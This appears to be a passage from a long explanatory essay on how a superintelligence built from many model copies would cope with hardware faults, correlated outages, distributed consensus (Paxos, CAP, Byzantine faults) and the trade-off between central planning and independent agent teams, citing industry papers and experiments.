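A chip can also produce a wrong result and keep running without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Most software is designed for processors that either work correctly or stop. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported that Google had found processors that silently produced wrong results because of faults that factory tests had missed. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described a faulty processor that caused rows to go missing from a database.

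Meta (2025) puts the rate of faults that sometimes make a chip compute wrongly at about one per thousand devices, so a cluster of a million chips would contain roughly a thousand faulty ones. Random bit flips, by comparison, used to affect about one device in a million.

Training spreads such errors because the groups average their gradients. One wrong gradient makes the average wrong, and every chip then applies it. Sometimes the error produces a value that is not a valid number, which spreads through the calculation until the job stops. Smaller errors are harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that a model's training error, the usual measure of progress, could stay about the same on faulty machines while its weights drifted away from the correct ones. This drift may often be harmless, since changing the order of the training data also leads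 to different weights.

Silent corruption regularly affects large training runs. Google expected it to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but some investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped above ten million.

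*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such chips, because many go wrong only on particular data. When the researchers repeated the calculation that had exposed a chip, some chips made an error every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million times. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Owners therefore have to keep testing chips for as long as they are running.

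ByteDance now looks for faulty chips by splitting the cluster into halves that train on the same data. The software is set up to remove all randomness, so the results should match to the last bit. Any difference shows which section of the cluster contains the fault, and training can resume without that section within an hour. The method has dealt with 40 incidents.

Google repeats any training step that looks suspicious. During the Gemini 2.5 training run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware errors in 6% of those, or about one in every 6,700 steps of the run. Its newest training chip, Ironwood, also repeats a random sample of its own calculations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this doesn't slow the chip down and has found defective units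 that every other test missed.

Researchers have also proposed software checks that need little compute, but have tested them only on small models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that detects harmful updates and recomputes the latest step. The largest model tested had 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protection that added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time in tests on models of about a billion weights.

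Accidental silent corruption is therefore manageable, but a deliberately altered part is a harder problem because it could compute correctly whenever it was being checked.

### One training run or many copies

Running a finished model is much less vulnerable to chip failures than training one, because the copies run independently. Suppose a million chips run 125,000 copies of a model, with eight chips each. At the Llama 3 rate, a chip still fails every three minutes, but the failure stops only one copy, and each copy runs for about nine months between failures. If it takes an hour to load the weights onto spare chips, about 20 of the 125,000 copies are out of service at any moment.

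A failed copy may lose the task it was working on, unless it had saved its notes elsewhere. Silent errors are also more contained than in training, because they don't change the weights. Meta warns that one faulty device can give wrong results to thousands of users, and that these results can get past privacy rules. But an owner can give important questions to a second copy on different chips.

A superintelligence might keep learning from the work of all its copies, which would require some synchronised training. A hardware failure during that training would delay its learning, but the copies could keep working with the weights they already had.

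### Shared causes

The calculations so far assume that parts fail independently. In a *correlated failure*, many parts fail at once because of something they share. Suppose a system has ten sites, each out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten are down together for 10⁻²⁰ of the time, which in practice means never. But if a tenth of each site's downtime comes from a cause that takes down every site at once, all ten are down together 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and adding an eleventh site with the same weakness would not reduce that.

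Some failures in AI clusters already come from causes that many servers share. In late 2023, a bug in driver software was the largest source of job failures in one of the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug stopped storage drives from saving new data, which caused a growing number of failures. Servers with the same driver or firmware have the same bug, so a spare server with the same software does not protect against it.

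A cloud outage on 20 October 2025 shows how far a shared fault can reach. Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. According to Amazon, the fault began in software that it had duplicated for safety. Three independent programs maintained the address record that other computers use to find the database. One fell behind and replaced a new version of the record with an old one, just as another was deleting old versions, and the deletion left the record empty. The database's own machines were working, but new connections couldn't find them for nearly three hours. Some of the services that depended on the database took most of the day to recover.

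On 18 November, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, changed the permissions on one of its databases. The change doubled the size of a file that its machines use to tell automated visitors from people. Cloudflare sent new versions of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a fixed size limit in the program that read it, and the program crashed. Much of the company's traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare has machines in hundreds of cities, but they were all running the same program on the same file.

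A superintelligence made of identical copies would have the same weakness, and the copies' shared weights would be a further common cause of failure. An input that makes one copy malfunction will probably do the same to the others, and an update that damages the model will damage every copy that installs it. If the ageing that Zheng and colleagues observed is typical, chips bought in one order could also start to go wrong at around the same time, although 23 chips are weak evidence for such a pattern.

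### What redundancy costs

When failures are independent, a larger system needs a smaller share of spares. Google's Ironwood machines have 9,216 chips in 144 racks, with 2,304 ordinary computers to control them. If each control computer worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would be working at once only a tenth of the time. But Google connects the racks through optical switches, so a job can use any racks that are working. Four jobs of 2,048 chips need 128 racks and leave 16 spare. At 99.9% reliability, control computer failures would put only about two racks out of service at a time, so 16 spares would be more than enough.

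A system of ten such racks would need at least one spare, or 10%. A system of 10,000 racks would have about 160 out of service on average and could nearly always manage with 200 spares, or 2%. Its owner would pay for far more repairs but would also have a far larger machine.

Redundancy in a large system is expensive in total, but size alone doesn't make the system fragile. It becomes fragile when every part has to wait for every other part, or when all the parts share something that can fail. Engineers have made a lot of progress on the first problem, though nobody has published results from a single run on a million chips.

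Identical spares don't protect a machine from a fault that all its parts share, because the spares have the same fault. An owner could instead use several kinds of chip, or install each update on a few copies of the model first. Keeping a fifth of the copies on the previous weights for a week would protect those copies from a bad update, but the system would run two different models during that week.

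## Keeping distant copies in agreement

Copies of one model on different continents have the same weights but receive different information, and sometimes they still have to agree, for example on which version of the weights is current or which copy may spend the last of a budget. *Consensus* is agreement by separate computers on one value, even when some of them fail. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) gives three requirements for it: every computer must choose the same value, one of them must have proposed that value, and each must eventually decide.

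Agreement is easy when the computers and the network never fail. It becomes hard mainly because, from a distance, a crashed computer looks the same as a slow one.

### The FLP theorem

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus in a fully *asynchronous* system if even one computer may crash. This result is called the FLP theorem. In a deterministic method, the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. In a fully asynchronous system, computers may run at any speed, and every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks and can't use timeouts.

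In the proof, each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, and the group must be able to reach either result. Changing one computer's value at a time can turn a starting position that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, so at some step a change to a single computer's value must change the result. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the others can't tell the positions before and after the change apart, so they must decide the same way in both. At least one of the two positions therefore leaves the result open. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open situation, some order of deliveries leads to another open situation without holding back any message for ever. The group may therefore never decide, even if nothing crashes.

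The theorem rules out a guarantee, and the endless run it describes requires very unlucky timing. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems can still have practical solutions, for instance if the computers make random choices or message delays are more predictable. Real networks deliver most messages within a known time. According to Gilbert and Lynch, consensus is possible if fewer than half of the computers crash and the network eventually behaves predictably for long enough. To tolerate *f* crashes, the predictable period must last *f* + 2 rounds of messages, which is about a fifth of a second for five servers on different continents tolerating two crashes.

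### How Paxos works

Most practical systems use *Paxos* or a close relative. Paxos continues as long as a majority of participants is available, whereas two-phase commit, an older method, can stall when a single participant fails (The Paper Trail, *Consensus Protocols*, 2009). Lamport, who invented Paxos, describes it in plain English in *Paxos Made Simple* (2001).

To propose a value, a server first picks a number and sends it to the other servers. Each server that replies promises to ignore any proposal with a lower number, and reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. Once a majority has replied, the proposer asks the servers to accept a value. If any of them reported an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it can choose any value. The decision is final when a majority accepts.

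Requiring a majority to accept each version keeps the copies in agreement because any two majorities share at least one member. Suppose servers A, B and C, out of five, accept version 7 of the weights, and then A and B crash. A new proposer needs replies from C, D and E, the only majority left. C reports version 7, so the proposer has to propose version 7 too.

Paxos can still fail to finish if two proposers keep overriding each other with higher-numbered proposals, so that neither gets a value accepted. The servers therefore elect a leader as the only proposer, and replace it if it sends no messages for too long. Replacing a leader that was only slow delays agreement but never causes the servers to choose two different values.

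The servers can repeat the procedure to agree on a numbered list of commands, which serves as a shared record of decisions. Only a few servers need to vote. If a billion copies of a model each sent a message to all the others, a single round would take about 10¹⁸ messages. Five ordinary computers can keep the record instead, and the copies can consult it. Google's Chubby service works this way, although most of its groups of servers are in a single data centre.

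### A decision across three continents

Suppose three continents each have one such server, with 10,000 kilometres of fibre between each pair. The leader sends its proposal to the other two and needs only one reply, because its own vote and one other make a majority. Light takes 50 milliseconds each way, so the decision takes about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a model generating 1,000 tokens a second produces about 100 tokens, or 75 words.

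| Where the request starts | Delay | Tokens written meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| At the leader's site | 100 ms | 100 |
| On another continent | 200 ms | 200 |
| At the site of a new leader, after one second of silence from the old one | 1,200 ms | 1,200 |

If each decision depends on the one before, the system can make about ten a second, or 864,000 a day. That is far more than the leadership of any human organisation makes. It can make unrelated decisions much faster, because the leader can send out one command before receiving the result of the previous one. The delay is too long for the copies to agree on every step of their reasoning, but it matters little for high-level plans.

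### When the network divides

A severed cable or a faulty router can split a network into parts that can't reach each other, which engineers call a *partition*. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a system has to give up either consistency or availability during a partition. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version, now called the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). In the theorem, *consistency* means the system behaves as if one server handled every request, one at a time. *Availability* means every request to a working server eventually gets a response. *Partition tolerance* means both must hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

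In the proof, a client on one side of a partition changes a value, and then a client on the other side asks for it. The second server hasn't received the change, so it must either return the old value, which breaks consistency, or never answer, which breaks availability. Clocks and timeouts make this dilemma rarer but don't remove it. If messages have a known maximum delay, a server can detect when one is lost, so it needs to give outdated answers only during a partition. Without a maximum delay, it can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so it may have to give a wrong answer even when no message has been lost.

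If a fault cut off Asia in the three-continent example, the other two servers would still be a majority and could keep making decisions. Copies in Asia would have to wait for the repair or act on the last information they received.

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) objects that this definition of availability has no time limit. A system that waits a week for a repair and then answers correctly counts as available, so the theorem applies only if a partition can last forever. The paper recommends asking instead how long an operation must wait for the network. The table shows the shortest wait that any method can achieve.

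| Guarantee | What it means | Writing waits for the network | Reading waits for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | the system behaves like a single copy | yes | yes |
| Sequential consistency | every site sees all changes in the same order, perhaps late | yes | no |
| Causal consistency | no site sees a change before the changes that led to it | no | no |

For sequential consistency, a designer can instead make reads slow and writes fast. Causal consistency is the strongest guarantee that never requires waiting. Kleppmann's version is more useful for judging a superintelligence because it shows how long agreement takes. Takahashi likewise reads the CAP and FLP theorems as limits on how fast a distributed system can guarantee a response.

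### Synchronised clocks

Google's database Spanner offers the strictest of these guarantees worldwide. Its sites use atomic clocks and GPS receivers, and its TrueTime software gives each server a range that is certain to contain the current time. Spanner stamps each change with a time, then waits until that time has definitely passed everywhere before it reports the change as complete. Any later change therefore gets a later stamp. In a 2012 talk, Lloyd put the uncertainty at 1 to 7 milliseconds, so the wait is shorter than the time a message takes to travel between continents.

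The clocks put changes in order and let a nearby server answer questions about the recent past without consulting the others. Spanner still needs a Paxos vote to make changes, and during a partition it gives up availability, as Krzyzanowski (2023) notes in a lecture. He adds that partitions cause only about 8% of Spanner's failures, because Google runs its own global network with at least three independent fibre connections to each data centre. *Spanner, TrueTime & The CAP Theorem* (Brewer, 2017) puts Spanner's availability at about 99.999% or better, which means no more than around five minutes of downtime a year.

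Google's Spanner database is good evidence that a well-funded owner can keep one consistent record across several continents. But the data on its network partitions come from peacetime, and an enemy might cut all three fibres connecting a data centre at once.

### Copies that give conflicting information

Paxos assumes that a broken server stops or falls behind. A faulty server, or one controlled by an attacker, might instead tell one site to install an update and another to wait. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies such failures through a story in which generals, some of them traitors, surround a city and communicate by messenger.

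Three generals can't reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger groups and show that coordinating despite *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

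That result applies to unsigned messages, on a network that delivers every message, identifies the sender and lets the receiver detect when a message is missing. If the generals can sign their orders so that nobody can forge or alter them, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

On a network that can delay messages indefinitely, signatures no longer help with the numbers. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why. Of *n* servers, *f* may be faulty and never reply, so the system must be able to proceed with *n* − *f* replies. But the silent servers may only be slow, in which case *f* of the replies could come from faulty ones. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber those *f*, so

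*n* > 3*f*, or at least 3*f* + 1 servers.

A system needs four sites to survive one compromised site. Castro and Liskov built a file system on this principle that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. Each change needs two round trips between sites, so it would take about 200 milliseconds if the sites were 10,000 kilometres apart.

A larger difficulty for copies of one model is that the formula counts every faulty server, whatever the cause. Castro and Liskov assume that servers fail independently, and recommend giving each one different software, a different operating system and a different administrator. Copies with identical weights share their flaws, so a message that misleads one may mislead all four, in which case they will vote unanimously for a wrong answer.

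The copies also need the same input for their votes to be meaningful. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock just as it changes and get different times, though nothing is broken. Two copies with different memories could likewise disagree without either being faulty.

### Acting without communication

Copies can often avoid voting. Gilbert and Lynch note that the CAP theorem doesn't apply to a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of π, because every server can work out the same answer alone. More generally, Lamport notes that deterministic servers produce identical results if they execute the same commands in the same order. A language model's owner can make it deterministic by fixing the random numbers it uses to choose tokens and making every chip round its calculations identically.

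Identical weights also let one copy predict another more reliably than people can predict even close colleagues. A copy in Virginia can work out how a copy in Japan will respond to a price rise by running the same weights on the same information. The prediction takes as much computation as the original decision, but the copies don't need to exchange a message.

Standing rules require even less communication. In Paxos, for example, each server draws its proposal numbers from its own set, so two servers never pick the same number. Copies could divide work in the same way, with copy 12 taking every task whose number ends in 12.

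The copies can't reliably predict each other's decisions once their memories differ. If the copy in Japan has just learned that a supplier is bankrupt, the copy in Virginia lacks a fact it needs to work out what the Japanese copy will decide. More intelligence would improve its guess but couldn't make it certain, for the same reason that the isolated server in the CAP proof can't detect a change on the other side of the network partition. At 1,000 tokens a second, a copy writes 3.6 million tokens in an hour, so its memory can soon contain a lot that the others lack.

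Copies with different memories are more likely to act alike if they follow simple rules than if they rely on shared judgement. Two such copies can both obey an instruction to spend no more than a million dollars, but if they are told to retaliate when an attack seems likely, one may retaliate while the other does not.

### Merging what the copies learn

An owner could make the copies match again by merging their memories. Consider a million copies of a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, which is faster than today's hardware allows. In an hour they would produce 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 14 terabytes of text. Sending that to one place is easy and would take 19 minutes on a link of 100 gigabits per second.

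Reading the hour's output is much harder. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, so one copy would need 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to read it all, which would take eight H100s 29 years at 40% of their peak speed. Even if the copies kept only one token in a million, each would spend a quarter of every hour reading. The copies would do better to put their notes in a shared database and look up what they need, though each would still act mostly on its own experience.

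The alternative is to train the experience into the weights. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so learning from everything would occupy about 6 million H100s continuously. Learning from the most useful thousandth would take about 6,000, a tiny fraction of the 8 million chips needed to run the copies at eight chips each. The amount of computation is manageable if a small sample contains most of the lessons, but it is uncertain whether one does. Training on new material can also damage old skills, so the owner would have to test each new version before all the copies adopted it.

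The rule for merging copies matters as much as the resources merging takes. Observations are easy to combine because a database can keep every report with its time and place, whatever order they arrive in. Contradictory reports are harder to reconcile. If the database keeps only the latest one, it may discard the correct one. If it averages them, one faulty copy can shift the result in proportion to its error. Lamport and colleagues use a majority or a median, which a few false reports can't move far.

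No merging rule can undo conflicting actions that copies have already taken. If two copies promise the same warehouse to different buyers, merging their memories will reveal the mistake, but they can still keep only one of the promises.

### Global and local decisions

A decision has to be global when two sites could each make a reasonable choice but the two choices would conflict. Examples are appointing a leader, replacing the weights, changing the standing instructions and signing a treaty. Most of these can wait a fifth of a second. A copy can answer a customer, repair a machine or record an observation alone, because these actions affect only one place or have results that are easy to merge.

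Some decisions can be made locally in some circumstances but need coordination between sites in others. Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline that sells seats from several sites. While the plane is nearly empty, each site can rely on outdated figures, because a few unreported sales do no harm. As it fills up, the sites have to check with each other more often to avoid selling the same seat twice.

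The centre can also make a global decision once so that many later ones can be local. If ten sites share a budget of $10 million, they can vote once to give each site $1 million. As long as each site stays within its share, together they cannot overspend the total, even during a partition, although one may run out while another has money to spare.

If a site with such an allowance stops responding, the centre can't tell whether the site has been destroyed or is still spending, so it can't safely give the remaining money to another site. A common solution is to make each allowance expire unless the centre renews it. With a one-hour limit, a site that loses contact must stop spending within the hour, and the centre can reassign the money after an hour plus a small margin for clock error.

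## Central direction compared with many independent agents

Even if a central system can reach agreement with its distant parts, it still has to choose how much to decide for them. If agents work better when they make their own choices than when they follow a planner, a loose group of AI systems could outperform a centralised superintelligence with the same hardware.

Independent agents may be copies of one model that share an aim but use their own judgement about how to pursue it, as field officers do, or they may have separate owners and aims, as firms in a market do. Much of the theory in favour of decentralisation comes from the study of markets, and some of it doesn't apply to copies that share weights and aims.

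### When adding agents reduces output

In the 1990s the computer scientist Neil Gunther extended Amdahl's law to include the cost of coordination:

relative output = *N* / (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of agents, and the result is in multiples of what one agent produces. *a* represents contention, the share of the work for which agents must queue, for example because one planner has to approve it. *b* represents the cost of keeping each pair of agents up to date with each other. If *b* is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with *a* as the serial share. Otherwise the last term eventually outgrows the rest, because the number of pairs grows with the square of *N*. Output is highest at

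*N* = √((1 − *a*)/*b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.0001. The best number of agents is then √(0.99/0.0001), or about 100, and together they produce 34 times as much as one. The table shows the output for three values of *b*, with *a* fixed at 0.01.

| Agents | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.000001 | *b* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 83 | 9.0 |
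| 10,000 | 99 | 50 | 0.99 |

At the highest *b*, 10,000 agents together produce slightly less than one agent working alone. Reducing coordination overhead a hundredfold raises the number of agents at which output peaks only tenfold, to about 1,000.

Dividing the agents into teams helps more, because most pairs then never have to deal with each other. With *b* at 0.0001, ten separate teams of 100 agents together produce 336 times as much as one agent. If coordination between the teams reduces their output by the same proportion as it would for ten single agents, they produce about 305 times as much, compared with 9 times for the same thousand agents in one undivided group.

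A central planner also removes the need for pairwise dealings. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, note that a hub needs only *n* links, while agents that all deal with each other directly need *n*(*n* − 1). For a thousand agents, that is 1,000 links instead of 999,000. Central direction therefore lowers *b*, but it raises *a* because agents may have to queue for the planner. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agents need each other's results and how much the planner insists on approving. Engineers find *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to measurements of a working system, so nobody knows their values for a superintelligence.

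### Experiments on small teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, each agent worked alone and a final step joined their answers. A centralised team had an orchestrator that divided the task and checked the results. Members of a decentralised team debated until they agreed, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between members. Every arrangement had the same total budget for reasoning, so each team member had less to use than a single agent did.

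The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The type of task made far more difference than whether one agent directed the others. Financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The steps in the Minecraft tasks depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Over all six sets of tasks, single agents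 succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralised teams 46.3% and decentralised teams 47.7%.

Teams were most useful where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. This result held up best under statistical checks, and on two sets of tasks it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. As models improve, single agents will pass 45% on more of today's tasks and teams will be less useful for those tasks, but the models' owners will probably also give them harder ones.

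Centralised teams were better at containing errors. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of how much extra work the errors caused. The share of tasks that failed was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. An orchestrator's checks are useful, but the figure of 17.2 exaggerates the danger of working without one.

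The number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, a team of ten needs about 157 turns, whereas single agents averaged 7.2. The formula was fitted to the averages of a few kinds of team, and it gives 5.5 turns for one agent instead of 7.2, so it is weak evidence about teams of hundreds. In tests with up to nine agents, one older Google model did best in teams of seven, and a stronger Google model gained little from expanding a centralised team beyond five. Both results are consistent with the peak in Gunther's formula.

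Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways that teams of agents fail, and Kim and colleagues use their three main groups: badly specified tasks, agents that work at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments caused errors at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, whose members had to both follow an orchestrator and negotiate with each other.

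A mixture of central and local control can work well in other designs, though the evidence is weak. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen settings, from fully central to fully decentralised, with five agents that all used the same model. In five of six cases, at least one intermediate setting beat both extremes. But thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate, so even if all fifteen were equally good and differed only by luck, an intermediate one would come first in about five cases out of six.

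Outside such experiments, teams usually use more computation than single agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts the difference at 3 to 10 times as many tokens for an equivalent task, because agents need their own copies of the background material, message each other and summarise the work they hand over. This overhead may shrink. Many current teams consist of ordinary models with instructions on how to cooperate, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models for teamwork instead.

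### Larger teams

Large teams do best at searching, because one agent rarely needs another's results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They had no leader, but they shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and sent them to a separate agent for a final decision. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. In a comparison group, Anthropic assigned agents to particular parts of the code and let them work without contact. This group found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

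The cooperating and isolated agents found about the same number of flaws per token in the code that the isolated agents had permission to search. Overall, the cooperating agents seem to have been three times as efficient, but about half of their discoveries lay outside that code. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common. The cooperating agents chose where to look and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, while the isolated agents were assigned to places that the cooperating agents had neglected. An owner would therefore gain from using both methods.

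Building one large program is harder, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game. Some teams had no set structure, some had prescribed roles, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments the others had to accept. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. In the teams of 80, Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code, few of which were accepted. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. The test is weak evidence against central direction in general, because the CEO was a copy of the same model as its subordinates and apparently had no better information. Kim and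 colleagues similarly found that in web research, a centralised team gained more from stronger subordinates than from a stronger orchestrator.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger search, in which about 950 Claude agents examined DNA databases for 21 hours, equivalent to more than two years of continuous work by one agent. The agents found a previously unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single agent had noticed the unusual repeats in the DNA by eye.

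It isn't clear how much the agents decided for themselves. In October 2026, CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre considered the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The run shows that hundreds of agents can usefully share a search, but not whether more or less central direction would have worked better, because nobody ran a comparison.

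### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Economists have long argued about whether one office could run an economy. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices and production targets efficiently if it had enough information. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have this information. He wrote that much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ships are about to sail half-empty. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the centre.

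Hayek also doubted that a single mind could use all this knowledge even if it received it all. His alternative was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price sums up much local knowledge in one number, and nobody has to collect the details.

AI could weaken both objections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that sensors, sales records and machine learning already turn much local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy, and that AI can process far more of that data than any manager. They model the consequences for a firm with a headquarters and two local managers.

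In the model, contracts cannot cover every situation, so whoever owns an asset has an advantage when the parties divide the profits. A manager who owns her café will still benefit from knowing the neighbourhood's tastes if she falls out with the head office. She therefore puts more effort into learning them than a manager who would leave with nothing. If her knowledge can't be transferred, the firm as a whole does better when she owns the café. If it can be transferred, ownership by headquarters is better whenever

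λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination under headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below that level.

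For *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their businesses, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 managers, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle ten businesses, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, coordination only has to make effort 1.2 times as valuable.

Retail chains show that a centre can run many similar shops. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began connecting its shops by satellite in 1987, and its central buyers decided what each shop would stock. But both companies bought their supplies at market prices and had competitors to learn from, so they are poor evidence that one centre could run an entire economy.

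Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces against centralisation. A distant centre reacts slowly, machines that learn from past data can fail in rare situations, and no contract, even one between AIs, can anticipate everything. They still expect AI to centralise decisions significantly, though perhaps not steadily, because local judgement is especially valuable in turbulent times.

Copies that share the centre's aims strengthen the case for centralisation. The managers in the model need ownership because they work harder when they keep some of the reward, but these copies need no such incentive. A copy can also send the centre everything in its working memory, which no human manager can do. But Hayek's point about the limits of a single mind still applies, because a million copies can produce in an hour what one copy would need decades to read. Faster hardware for the centre won't solve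 this if the copies get the same hardware and produce more to read.

Agents that share out knowledge among themselves may not use it well. In another test by Anthropic, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, taken together, favoured the better one. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. When one agent can take in all the relevant facts, letting it decide alone works better than having a group vote.

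### Whether one system can produce enough variety

Independent agents also try different things, and better communication doesn't remove this advantage. Most new companies fail, but a few find something that an established firm would never have funded. A field of genetically identical wheat is vulnerable to a single disease, while a mixed population usually includes some plants that survive. A centralised superintelligence would have to produce such variety within itself.

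Copies of a model produce surprisingly little variety by default. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When it asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents that had to share a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents converged on one of two meaningless options, although they were neither told to agree nor rewarded for it.

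Running more copies of a model helps find only ideas that the model has some chance of producing. If each copy has one chance in a thousand of trying an unusual approach, a thousand independent attempts will include it 63% of the time. But a million copies will all miss, without detecting the omission, an approach that the weights make practically impossible for the model to produce.

The simplest remedy is to add randomness. Biological evolution depends largely on random mutations, which a computer can easily imitate. A planner can also tell each copy to start from a different assumption or search a different area, which would have prevented most of the duplication in Anthropic's experiments.

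A large organisation can also create internal competition. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained as a league of agents that played against each other, including some whose only role was to find weaknesses in the rest. Although the agents competed, one training program ran the whole league for a single purpose.

Human organisations tend to struggle with internal projects that compete with their existing work. A company that funds an internal start-up may shut it down when it threatens an existing product, and the founders have less reason to work hard because they own little of it. Both problems come from conflicting interests, which copies of an AI with a common aim would not have. A central planner could let one group of copies make another's work obsolete without anyone resisting.

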